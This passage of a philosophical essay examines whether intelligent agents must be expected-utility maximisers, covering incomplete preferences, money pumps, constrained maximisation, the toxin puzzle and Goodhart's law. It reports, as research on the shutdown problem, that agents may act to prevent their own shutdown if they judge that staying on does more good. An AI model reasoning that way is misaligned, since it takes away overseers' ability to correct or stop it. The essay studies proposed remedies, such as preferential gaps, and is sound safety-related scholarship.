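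An agent can have several values and still put them on one scale. Suppose a farmer cares about both profit and lapwings, and values each breeding pair at 2,000 rand. Draining a wet meadow would bring him 50,000 rand and three pairs, worth 56,000 to him. Leaving it wet would bring 45,000 rand and six pairs, worth 57,000, so he leaves it wet. He has maximised on a scale that includes the birds, though a neighbour who looks only at the money will think he has wasted 5,000 rand. The exchange rate can vary, so that the tenth pair is worth less to him than the first. As long as he always has a rate, all his values fit into one utility function, and the argument about inefficiency applies to him as it would to someone who cares only about money.

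Refusing to trade one value for another doesn't necessarily avoid the argument either. An engineer may believe that no saving justifies any extra risk to life, and compare prices only when two designs are equally safe. She has no finite rate of exchange between safety and money, so she needs a list of numbers for each design instead of a single number. But she can still rank any two designs, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second, and look for the best one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes such rankings, called lexicographic, for robots that must be useful but also obey an instruction to shut down.

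### Two careers and a small improvement

The argument is in more trouble if some options are neither ranked nor equally good. Suppose Zanele has offers to work as an architect in Durban and as a vet in the Karoo. She knows a lot about both jobs and has thought about them for weeks, but she doesn't prefer either. It is tempting to conclude that she values them equally. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that she may not:

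1. Zanele doesn't prefer the architect's job to the vet's job, or the vet's job to the architect's.
2. If she valued them exactly equally, any improvement to one would make her prefer it.
3. The architects offer her another 5,000 rand a year. She prefers this to their first offer, but she still doesn't prefer it to the vet's job.
4. So she didn't value the two jobs equally, and she didn't prefer either of them.

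Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts two choices. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap between the egg and the album. An agent with at least one such gap has incomplete preferences.

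In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't of equal value. He took the mark of such cases to be that one option can be improved slightly without becoming better than the other. He didn't think these were just rough ties that closer inspection would break. He thought our reasons often leave several options open, and we then simply choose one.

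Ruth Chang agrees that the two options can be unequal without either being better, but denies that this makes them incomparable. Values can be comparable without a common unit, since nobody needs a unit of creativity to see that Mozart was more creative than a terrible sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with the terrible one and ending with Michelangelo, each very slightly better than the last. She argues that one tiny improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. If neither was more creative and they weren't exactly equal, there must be a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument is open to suspicion because arguments from tiny steps can also seem to prove that nobody is ever bald. But Raz and Chang agree that neither job has to be at least as good as the other, which is what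 matters here.

A sceptic might say that one job really is better and Zanele hasn't noticed. This objection is serious if the argument is about how good the jobs are, but weaker if it is about her preferences. She can lack a preference even if some fact about the jobs would give her one if she noticed it. She can tell exactly how much 5,000 rand is, so her difficulty is different from that of the bather who couldn't feel small differences in temperature.

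As in the bather's case, no single utility function can represent her preferences, but a set of functions can. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, shows that dropping completeness from a standard list of axioms leads to a set of expected utilities in place of a single one. Two functions are enough for Zanele's three options:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
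| Architect | 9 | 6 |
| Architect with 5,000 rand more | 10 | 7 |
| Vet | 6 | 9 |

She prefers one option to another only if both functions give it a higher number. The raise increases the number both functions give the architect's job, but still only one function puts that job above the vet's.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that the small-improvement argument and its variants needn't reveal an inability to choose rationally, and arguably do so only if preferences are complete. For example, if Zanele insisted that she had ranked everything, she would have to say that the vet's job tied with two offers, one of which she preferred to the other. She avoids this difficulty if she admits that her ranking has a gap.

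### No best option, and none better

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two meanings of "best". An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option available. It is *maximal* if no available option is better. Every optimal option is also maximal, but the reverse isn't always true.

Among Zanele's three options, the architects' first offer isn't maximal, because their second is better. Their second offer and the vet's job are both maximal, but neither is optimal. She therefore can't follow the rule "take the best", but she can follow the rule "never take something when you could have something better". Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It should still walk to one of them.

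If an agent has finitely many options and its preferences don't run in a circle, at least one option is maximal, meaning that no other option is better. So Zanele can choose without passing over something better, unlike the player who had to name a number and could always have named a better one.

For the same reason, Zanele isn't a counterexample to the conceptual claim or the normative claim. She hasn't chosen inefficiency, since she hasn't turned down anything she prefers. But she hasn't maximised either, in the sense of choosing something at least as good as everything else. (Sen used "maximization" for choosing a maximal option, which can cause confusion.) People who accept the argument about inefficiency often treat "an intelligent agent won't knowingly waste anything" as if it meant "an intelligent agent is a maximiser". Zanele can accept the first statement and be an exception to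 the second, unless her preferential gap will eventually lead her to waste something.

### The money pump

There is a well-known argument that it will. Call the architects' better offer A+, their original offer A, and the vet's job B.

1. Zanele has accepted A+.
2. A recruiter offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may agree.
3. The recruiter then offers to swap B for A. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may agree again.
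4. She now has A, although she could have kept A+, which she prefers.

If she knew in advance that both offers were coming, she has knowingly given up 5,000 rand a year for nothing. Chang suggested this sequence in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses a version of it with fruit in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An agent has a gap in its preferences between an apple and an orange, and the gap remains if the apple becomes slightly worse. The agent may therefore swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the worse apple.

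Gustafsson's general case rests on two principles. First, it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Second, if a combination of preferences would force you to be irrational in even one possible situation, having those preferences is always irrational. He thinks rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so being unlikely to meet such a recruiter is no defence.

But nothing in this sequence forces Zanele to lose. Someone whose preferences run in a circle, like the traveller who paid to end up back in San Francisco, has a positive reason to make each trade, whereas Zanele merely has no objection to each of her swaps. She could turn down either one without acting against her preferences, and would then lose nothing. Gustafsson relies on principles of precaution to get a version that does force the loss. Roughly, these require an agent to avoid a situation in which it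 might permissibly make itself worse off, if going there can't make it better off. This seems too cautious, because Zanele has no need to refuse the first swap if she can be sure of refusing the second.

Thornley turns this into a general policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, Zanele would refuse A. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes it act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones.

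The policy never requires a sacrifice from an agent that thinks ahead. Suppose it did. Zanele has turned down A+ and must choose between X and Y. She prefers X to Y, but the policy rules out X because she prefers A+ to X, so she has to take Y. By transitivity, she also prefers A+ to Y. She therefore gave up A+ for a choice between two options she liked less, which an agent that thinks ahead wouldn't have done.

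The policy does require Zanele to look back. Gustafsson's money pumps rely partly on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. So once Zanele is a vet, it shouldn't matter whether she once had a better offer from the architects. The principle is attractive because it implies that sitting through a bad film because you paid for the ticket is irrational. But people who do that act against their present preferences, whereas Zanele uses the past only to choose between options that her present preferences leave open, and I can't see what is wrong with that.

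### Are there coherence theorems?

The dispute about gaps matters to writers on AI because many of them have relied on what they call coherence theorems. These supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Yudkowsky completes the argument by claiming that strong enough optimisation will stop an agent from following such strategies.

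Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none proving that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, ties expected utility to the four conditions for coherence, one of which is completeness, but it isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker could profit from someone with inconsistent beliefs, restrict the agent's probabilities and not its preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who tried to show that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility but overlooked completeness.

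Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they depend on assumptions that one can reasonably reject, so they aren't theorems. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions also assume completeness. He had earlier argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete.

John Wentworth has since published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), so Thornley's title may no longer be literally true. But the theorem concerns a toy world in which each action has one possible result and the agent's values are about the state of the world at one final time. This falls far short of showing that every advanced agent has complete preferences.

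Petersen strengthens Thornley's defence. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may choose any plan that is acceptable now, unless it was worse than another such plan from an earlier point of view. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proof assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which at least one step is a strict preference, so they don't have to be transitive.

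### Would it pay to close the gap?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences can usually gain by removing them, even if it already avoids losses. They imagine sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, because John vetoes a swap to anchovy, or with anchovy, because David vetoes a swap to pepperoni.

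Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John sometimes allows a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David sometimes allows one from anchovy to pepperoni. If John and David set the chances correctly, they will end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. The utilities below are Wentworth and Lorell's, and the percentages are invented to show the effect.

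| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Evenings without the contract | Evenings with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 30% | 40% |

John's average rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences. They present the argument as a sketch and point out that John and David are oddly short-sighted, because the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but never when they consider a swap.

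Thornley pressed this point in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. If the pair can foresee that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, they can accept both swaps without a contract, because they prefer the result to mushroom. If they can't foresee it, missing the pepperoni gives them no reason to change, because they won't know they missed it. Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat each swap as a lottery over what may follow, and refuse any lottery that is worse than another available one.

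Thornley also gave a case in which closing the gap in advance doesn't help. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. It is equally likely to be in a situation where choosing A means missing A+ and in one where choosing B means missing B+. Its chance of missing something better is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, always choosing B would reduce the chance to 0.4. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that a designer may sometimes do well to give a short-sighted machine complete preferences, but this depends on what the machine is likely to meet. Another commenter noted that their argument also assumes reversible trades and many opportunities to make them. That is reasonable for pizza, but few people change career often enough for the averages to matter.

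A subtler worry is that the agent's own policy will close the gaps in its preferences. Each time Zanele turns something down, Thornley's rule excludes more of her future options, so she may end up behaving like someone with complete preferences. Thornley conceded that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices. Petersen argues that this won't happen if the agent can foresee its possible choices, because it is only carrying out one of several plans that were acceptable at the start. If it can't foresee them, he proves that, in a class of cases, some gaps remain however many choices it faces.

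In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that such an agent picks a plan at the beginning and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that if we offered the agent A, A+ and B again, it might choose A+ even though it chose B before, so we would be wrong to infer that it preferred B. This seems right to me. Any single course of behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits the agent's behaviour tells us little about whether its preferences are complete.

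Petersen's purpose was practical. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates conditions under which, as Thornley showed, agents will choose to prevent their own shutdown if they think they can do more good by staying on. Thornley proposed giving a machine preferential gaps between being shut down at different times, so that it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. This solution would fail if capable machines had to close their gaps, but nobody has shown that they have to. Thornley did concede the weaker point that an agent with gaps may not mind losing them.

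### A sealed envelope

Gaps cause a different kind of trouble when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains Zanele's contract as an architect and which contains her contract as a vet. A friend then adds 1,000 rand to the left-hand envelope. The left-hand envelope now gives her the same chance of each job as the right-hand one, plus the money, so surely she should take it.

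But whichever way the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. If the left contains the architect's contract and 1,000 rand, the right contains the vet's contract, and 1,000 rand is too little to settle the choice between them. The same is true if the contracts are swapped. The right-hand envelope therefore never does worse than the left-hand one. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse. The rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, favours the left-hand envelope because of its better chances. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine this principle for such agents in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

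If Zanele takes the right-hand envelope, it is hard to say whether she has chosen inefficiency. She has turned down the same chances plus 1,000 rand, but when she opens both envelopes she won't find anything she would rather have had. I would take the money. An agent with complete preferences never faces this conflict, so a defender of the normative claim can fairly count it as a disadvantage of incomplete preferences.

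### Values that an agent honours

So far, we have treated values as things to get more of. Philip Pettit, who objected to Slote's house-seller example, also helped establish the distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. Promoting privacy means bringing about as much of it as possible, while honouring it means respecting it in one's own conduct, even if this leads to less privacy overall. Suppose a clerk is snooping through dozens of patients' files, and a doctor could identify the clerk by reading one file herself without permission. She would read it if she only wanted to promote privacy, but she may leave it closed if she honours privacy.

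Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that honouring a value involves a different kind of reasoning from choosing a means. Someone who wants peace may pursue disarmament because it would help bring peace about. But someone who knocks before entering your room intends to respect your privacy, and sees knocking as part of doing so rather than as a means to some further result. Sylvan describes this person as acting for the sake of privacy, and points out that we can act for the sake of a person or a value as well as for a result. Similarly, you may own warmer scarves but treasure one because a friend gave it to you, not because it helps produce friendship.

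This is close to Piper's distinction between causing an end and redescribing an action, but Sylvan goes much further and claims that practical reasoning can do without means and ends altogether. On this view, most of what we call means are either parts of a larger activity or preconditions for it. Laying a block is part of building a toy house, for example, while buying the blocks is a precondition. Sylvan also thinks treating one's own actions purely as means is alienating, like working one's hands as puppets.

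I don't find this stronger claim convincing. Plenty of people catch a bus just to get to work and feel no vertigo about it. Calling the purchase of the blocks a precondition doesn't remove questions about efficiency either, since one shop may sell them for half the price of another. But the argument about inefficiency has a problem even if only *some* reasoning works as Sylvan describes, because step 5 treats every reason as an end that the choice serves. The doctor's reason for leaving the file closed isn't a result of leaving it closed.

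A defender can try to turn honouring back into promoting by describing a result that the doctor's choice does maximise, which philosophers call consequentialising. The result can't be "as few invasions of privacy as possible", because she would then have to read the file. "As few invasions *by me* as possible" is better, but it would require her to read one file today if that would prevent her from reading two next month, and she may refuse that as well. The defender needs something like "no invasion by me now".

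With that description, the defender can represent her as a maximiser. The description is short and correctly predicts that she will leave the next file closed too, so it isn't empty like the twitching robot's utility function. Sylvan accepts that we can model such actions from the outside as "constitutive means" to a state of affairs, but thinks this misrepresents how the person reasons. The model also gives the defender very little, because calling leaving the file closed an efficient way to avoid opening it now means only that she left it closed.

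None of this proves that the doctor is right. Sylvan says that it may be possible to reason this way even if we shouldn't, and a critic may think that anyone who cares about privacy ought to care about the dozens of patients whose files the clerk will read. That is a moral argument about what privacy requires, and calling the doctor inefficient doesn't settle it. The charge of inefficiency would be fairer if she honoured privacy wastefully, for example by driving across town for a patient's signature when she knew that a phone call would do.

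## Can an agent serve its own aims better by not trying to optimise?

The doctor who leaves the patient's file closed isn't trying to maximise privacy, but even someone who does want to maximise something may get more of it by not trying. For example, trying to fall asleep can keep a person awake. If the same is true of an agent's aims as a whole, an intelligent agent could have a good reason to stop optimising.

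### Aiming at happiness

An egoistic hedonist thinks he should get as much pleasure as he can over his whole life. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that the desire for pleasure defeats itself if it becomes too strong, because most pleasures depend on caring about something else. A man who joins a choir purely for pleasure, and keeps checking how much he is having, will probably enjoy it less than the tenor next to him who is thinking about the music. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. Sidgwick didn't think it refuted hedonism, since a hedonist who knows about the problem can let himself become absorbed in other things.

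Peter Railton explained how this could work in a 1984 paper, *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. A subjective hedonist decides what to do by asking what will make him happiest. An objective hedonist does whatever would actually make him happiest, however he decides on it. Railton's "sophisticated" hedonist wants the happiest life he can have, and for that reason doesn't always ask what will make him happiest. For example, he might sing in a choir because he loves singing, but he would leave if he came to believe that it was making his life less happy overall.

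This man uses happiness as a standard for judging how he lives, but not as a procedure for choosing what to do. John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction about morality. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, quotes Mill's complaint that critics of utilitarianism "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". The distinction also applies to skilled work. An experienced fire commander often recognises a fire as a familiar kind and takes the first action that seems workable, without comparing alternatives. Her superiors may judge her by how many people she saves, but she would probably save fewer if they made her calculate the expected number before each order.

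Limited thinking power explains the fire commander's case better than the hedonist's. She has no time to calculate, and a faster thinker would have less reason not to. The hedonist spoils his pleasure by calculating about it. Darwall suggests that love and friendship may be similar, because they partly consist in having motives other than a desire to maximise value. An agent that could instantly calculate how much it benefits from each acquaintance would still have no friends if that benefit were its only reason for seeing people.

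A defender of the argument about inefficiency can accept all of this. If thinking about the music is the best way to enjoy the evening, the tenor is doing what best serves his end, and the man who keeps checking is the inefficient one. The argument is harder to defend when the disposition that serves someone best also leads them to do things that are clearly worse for them.

### A drug that makes you irrational

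Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), adapting an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold is risky, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them describing his car. The owner takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. The next time the robber threatens the children, the owner replies that he loves them, so the robber should go ahead. Threats are now useless, and the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive.

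Taking the drug was rational, although what the owner does under its influence is irrational. Parfit used the case to defend the self-interest theory, according to which a person should always do whatever would make their own life go best, against the charge that it is self-defeating. He called a theory *indirectly self-defeating* for someone if trying to achieve the aim it gives them causes them to achieve it less well.

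Trying to optimise can leave an agent worse off in two ways. A gambler who tries to win as much as possible may lose because he is bad at judging odds, but that is a fault in his judgement, not in the theory. More interestingly, someone can always do what is best for her in the circumstances and still end up worse off than if she had been a different sort of person, because other people respond to what she is like. For example, if she always gives in to threats when resisting would be worse for her, others have more reason to threaten her.

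Parfit didn't think this refuted the theory either. The theory implies that the owner should take the drug, and also that he acts irrationally once he has taken it. These claims are consistent because they are about different acts. A theory could even be *self-effacing*, meaning that by its own standard everyone should come to believe some other theory. It could still be true, just as it could be true that a patient will recover only if she never learns how ill she is.

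The drugged man isn't much of a counterexample to the conceptual claim, because it is doubtful that he is choosing anything at the time. Kate, another of Parfit's characters, is fully in control of herself. She is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, and she often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If she cared less, she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring, and her life would be worse overall. She therefore has a good reason to keep a desire that sometimes makes her do what is worse for her. But Kate wants good books as well as a good life, and her overwork may be very good for the books. Like Slote's soldier, she is a problem for the view that rational people always pursue their own good, but not for an argument about all of an agent's ends.

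### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier offered a case in which an agent seems to do worse by all its ends taken together. In *Morals by agreement* (1992, first published in 1986), Gauthier defends morality as a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interest. He starts from situations in which everybody does worse if each person directly maximises their own utility. The best-known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives your utility in one version. The other player faces the same choice.

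| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 1/3 |

You get 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two plain maximisers will therefore both defect and get 1/3 each, although they could have had 2/3 each by cooperating. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it recognises as another constrained maximiser, and otherwise acts as a plain maximiser would.

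Whether this pays depends on how well agents can read each other. Suppose agents meet at random and a share *r* of them are constrained. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained agents who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained agent mistakes a plain maximiser for one of its own kind, and the maximiser exploits it. All other meetings end with both agents defecting. The average utilities are then

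constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

plain: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

A constrained agent gains 1/3 each time it cooperates with another and loses 1/3 each time a plain maximiser exploits it. A plain maximiser gains 2/3 each time it exploits someone. The constrained agent does better on average if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

If half the agents are constrained, they do better than plain maximisers only when *p* is more than three times *q*. When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, for example, constrained agents average about 0.43 and plain maximisers 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, plain maximisers average about 0.47 and constrained agents 0.40. The condition is much stricter when constrained agents are rare. If only a tenth are constrained, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*.

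Constraint is therefore not always worth having. Darwall notes that some people may pretend to be constrained well enough to do better than if they really were. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which could happen if one constrained agent recognises another that fails to recognise it. He still found the argument defective, because it arguably works only for a single newcomer to a population of simple rule-followers who aren't rational choosers.

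This is a serious objection because the formula treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing what kind of agent to be, *r* depends on their choices. When *p* is four times *q*, constrained agents do better than plain maximisers only if more than a third of the population is constrained. A population made up entirely of plain maximisers would stay that way, because none of its members would gain by changing alone. But if enough agents are constrained, a plain maximiser will do worse than they do, even though it makes the best available choice every time.

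### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Suppose that constraint does benefit the agent, and that Thandi is a constrained maximiser. She and a neighbouring farmer, also a constrained maximiser, have agreed to help with each other's harvests. He has already helped with hers. She now helps with his, even though she is about to emigrate, doesn't care what happens to his crop, and would suffer no consequences for breaking the agreement.

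Gauthier thinks an act like Thandi's is rational. He relies on what Darwall calls the Inheritance Principle, under which a fully rational agent's choices are rational if they come from rational dispositions to choose. Thandi's disposition is rational because it gives her more utility than any other would, and it requires her to help her neighbour.

Parfit objected that this reasoning undermines itself. If plain maximising is the correct theory of rational action, then constrained maximising isn't. If plain maximising is incorrect, it doesn't matter that a plain maximiser would choose to become constrained. He also thought threats are a counterexample to the principle. Suppose a woman makes herself disposed to burn down her own house if her neighbour steals her bicycle, and makes sure he knows it. This disposition might be useful, since he would be unlikely to risk the fire. But if he steals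 the bicycle anyway, it would be absurd for her to burn down the house. According to Darwall, Gauthier simply rejects Parfit's counterexample.

Darwall finds a better answer to the charge of self-undermining. Gauthier can say that rationality belongs first to a person's character, and that acts are rational only because a rational person would be disposed to choose them. He can then argue for constraint without assuming that plain maximising is the correct theory of action. But Darwall sees a tension here, because Gauthier judges dispositions by how much utility they bring. If utility is what matters most, it is hard to see why we shouldn't judge acts the same way, and by that standard Thandi should stay at home.

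### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) described a case in which the reasons for having an intention have nothing to do with carrying it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner confirms your intention, the money will be in your account by tomorrow morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging for someone to punish you if you don't drink.

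You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can only make you ill. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they want to, just as they can't believe whatever they want to, because reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports a widespread but not universal view that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

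The same difficulty arises for Thandi. She had a good reason to intend to help her neighbour, because he might not have helped her otherwise. But a reason to form an intention isn't necessarily a reason to carry it out, and once her own harvest was in, she had nothing to gain by helping him.

Edward McClennen, who like Gauthier rejects the idea that rational agents are plain maximisers, replied with a theory of "resolute" choice. On this theory, you should compare whole plans in advance, choose the best one you can carry out, and stick to it unless something unexpected happens. You can't carry out a plan to get the money without drinking the toxin, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink and so won't be paid. That leaves a choice between being a millionaire with a day's illness and having neither, and almost everyone would prefer the first. *On the Rationalist* (2009)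 cites McClennen's description of the problem as one of coordination within one person. You tonight and you tomorrow both want to be rich, but this is possible only if you can rely tonight on what you will do tomorrow.

Andreou (2004), in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, explains that a resolute agent should keep only those intentions it did well to form and couldn't have formed without being resolute. This condition prevents the theory from requiring people to carry out every foolish plan they have made.

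The dispute is about what you should compare when you decide tomorrow afternoon whether to drink. McClennen compares the plans that were available the night before, whereas his critics compare the outcomes that are still possible, which are being rich and ill or being rich and well. *On the Rationalist* points out that a supporter of drinking must show that the reason to drink outweighs the reasons not to, and not just that there is some reason. A payment that has already arrived seems too weak a reason to make yourself ill. McClennen can reply that resolute people end up richer, but Parfit's robbery shows that circumstances can reward irrationality, and the billionaire may be offering another such reward.

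Andreou suggests a third possibility, in which drinking would be irrational but a rational agent can still intend to drink. Her "belief-economising" agent predicts its own future choices only when it needs to. The prize depends only on what the agent intends, so it doesn't need to ask whether it will really drink. It forms the intention, collects the money, and may well change its mind when it thinks about the afternoon ahead. Andreou thinks people often plan this way, as when someone intends to finish a paper tomorrow but a little thought would reveal a long list of urgent chores.

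But Andreou grants that this may not work for an agent who is always aware of the correct theory of rationality and of the fact that she follows it. If drinking is irrational under that theory, she will be sure that she won't drink, so she can't intend to. An agent that fully understands its own intelligence may therefore miss a million dollars that a less reflective one would get. This complicates the argument about inefficiency, which treats self-understanding only as a way to find better means.

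### Errors in the measure

All these agents know exactly what their options are worth to them. Most agents have to estimate, and the highest estimate tends to be too high even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85, because it is the one with the highest error. With ten options the figure is about 1.5, and with a hundred it is about 2.5. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this "the optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper.

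In this example the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, since the options are equally good. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the agent can also choose the wrong option. Suppose a publisher knows that the true value of manuscripts varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A careful reader, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, scores one manuscript at 1.5. An erratic reader, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, scores another at 3. If everything is normally distributed, the publisher's best guess at a manuscript's value is its score divided by 1 plus the square of the standard deviation of the reader's errors. That gives 1.5/2 = 0.75 for the first manuscript and 3/5 = 0.6 for the second, so she should take the first, even though its score is only half as high.

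This isn't an argument against optimising, because a publisher who corrects the scores before choosing optimises better than one who takes them at face value.

The problem is harder when the measure leaves out something important. The blog post written to make the strongest case for inefficiency relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A school that picks its teaching methods by their effect on test scores will find some that raise scores by educating pupils and others that raise them by drilling pupils in exam tricks. The harder the school searches for the highest-scoring method, the more likely it is to find tricks.

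One reader replied that such a school is inefficient, since it wanted educated pupils and got high marks. The reader added that more measurement doesn't always help, because a school could spend everything on collecting data and have nothing left for teaching. This seems right, but it doesn't help a school that can't tell which of its methods are tricks. That school may do better to settle for a method with good results and a sensible explanation than to look for the highest score. Some AI researchers want to build a similar restraint into machines. A defender can argue that this is efficient too, because it produces better-educated pupils on average, but the school is then no longer maximising anything it can measure.

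### Spare capacity

The same blog post argues that efficient systems tend to be brittle. If every resource is in use, little is left over when something goes wrong. Suppose a dairy's only cooling pump has a one in ten chance of failing in any year, and a failure would spoil milk worth 500,000 rand. A spare pump costs 20,000 rand a year and, if it always works when needed, saves 50,000 rand a year on average. But in nine years out of ten the spare will go unused, and it may look like waste to an auditor.

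Buying the spare pump is efficient once we account for breakdowns, so an owner who gets rid of it to save money is making a mistake. The blog post reaches a similar conclusion about the essay as a whole, that the value of "efficiency" depends heavily on which improvements we count as efficiency gains.

However, spare capacity also helps with problems that nobody has foreseen. The dairy's owner may keep some cash and an empty shed without being able to say what they are for or how likely she is to need them. She has a good reason to keep something in reserve, but without probabilities she can't show that one empty shed is better than two. The post similarly argues that few people would try speculative research ideas if every project had to earn the same return quickly, although no one can say in advance which of those ideas will be worth the money.

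### Optimising one level up

The hedonist, the publisher and the dairy owner with her spare pump still seem to be optimising, but they optimise habits, dispositions and reserves instead of single acts, much as Russell and Subramanian optimised whole programs. Each of them gives up something that looks efficient on a narrow view and gets more of what they want.

This is less clearly right for Thandi, because her disposition maximises her utility but helping her neighbour doesn't. Darwall mentions a simple way to remove the conflict. Utility can reflect any preference, so Thandi might prefer to keep agreements of this kind. If other people can see that her preference is strong enough, they will make agreements with her, and she maximises her utility when she keeps them. Some people are surely like this. But the defender can't assume that Thandi is one of them merely because she helped. By that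 reasoning, any behaviour would again count as maximising.

If Thandi has no such preference, she sees a better means to her ends and, without making any mistake, passes it over because of the kind of agent she is. This description contains no obvious contradiction, so it counts against the conceptual claim. The normative claim is stronger, because Parfit can say that her disposition was excellent but that acting on it was irrational. But this criticism has little force if a disposition to avoid such irrationality would have left her worse off.

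Like the nurse with her protocol, Thandi need not have chosen her policy by optimising either. Most people who keep their agreements learned to do so as children and have never compared honesty with the alternatives.

Even an agent that chooses its dispositions by optimising can't always be free to reconsider them. Railton's hedonist can ask at any time whether the choir is still making him happy, as long as he doesn't ask too often. If Thandi were equally free to reconsider, then as soon as her neighbour had finished helping her, she would notice that her disposition no longer benefited her and drop it. A neighbour who could read her well would have foreseen this and not helped. She can review her disposition between agreements, but it helps her only if she won't abandon it halfway through one. Similarly, the drug protects the owner of the safe only if he can't recover his senses before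 the robber leaves.

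## Would an agent content with "good enough" rewrite itself as a maximiser?

Thandi keeps her agreements partly because she can't change her character whenever it suits her, but a machine that can edit its own code might be able to. According to one version of the stability claim, satisficers can exist, but any satisficer able to rewrite itself will become a maximiser.

### Armstrong's argument

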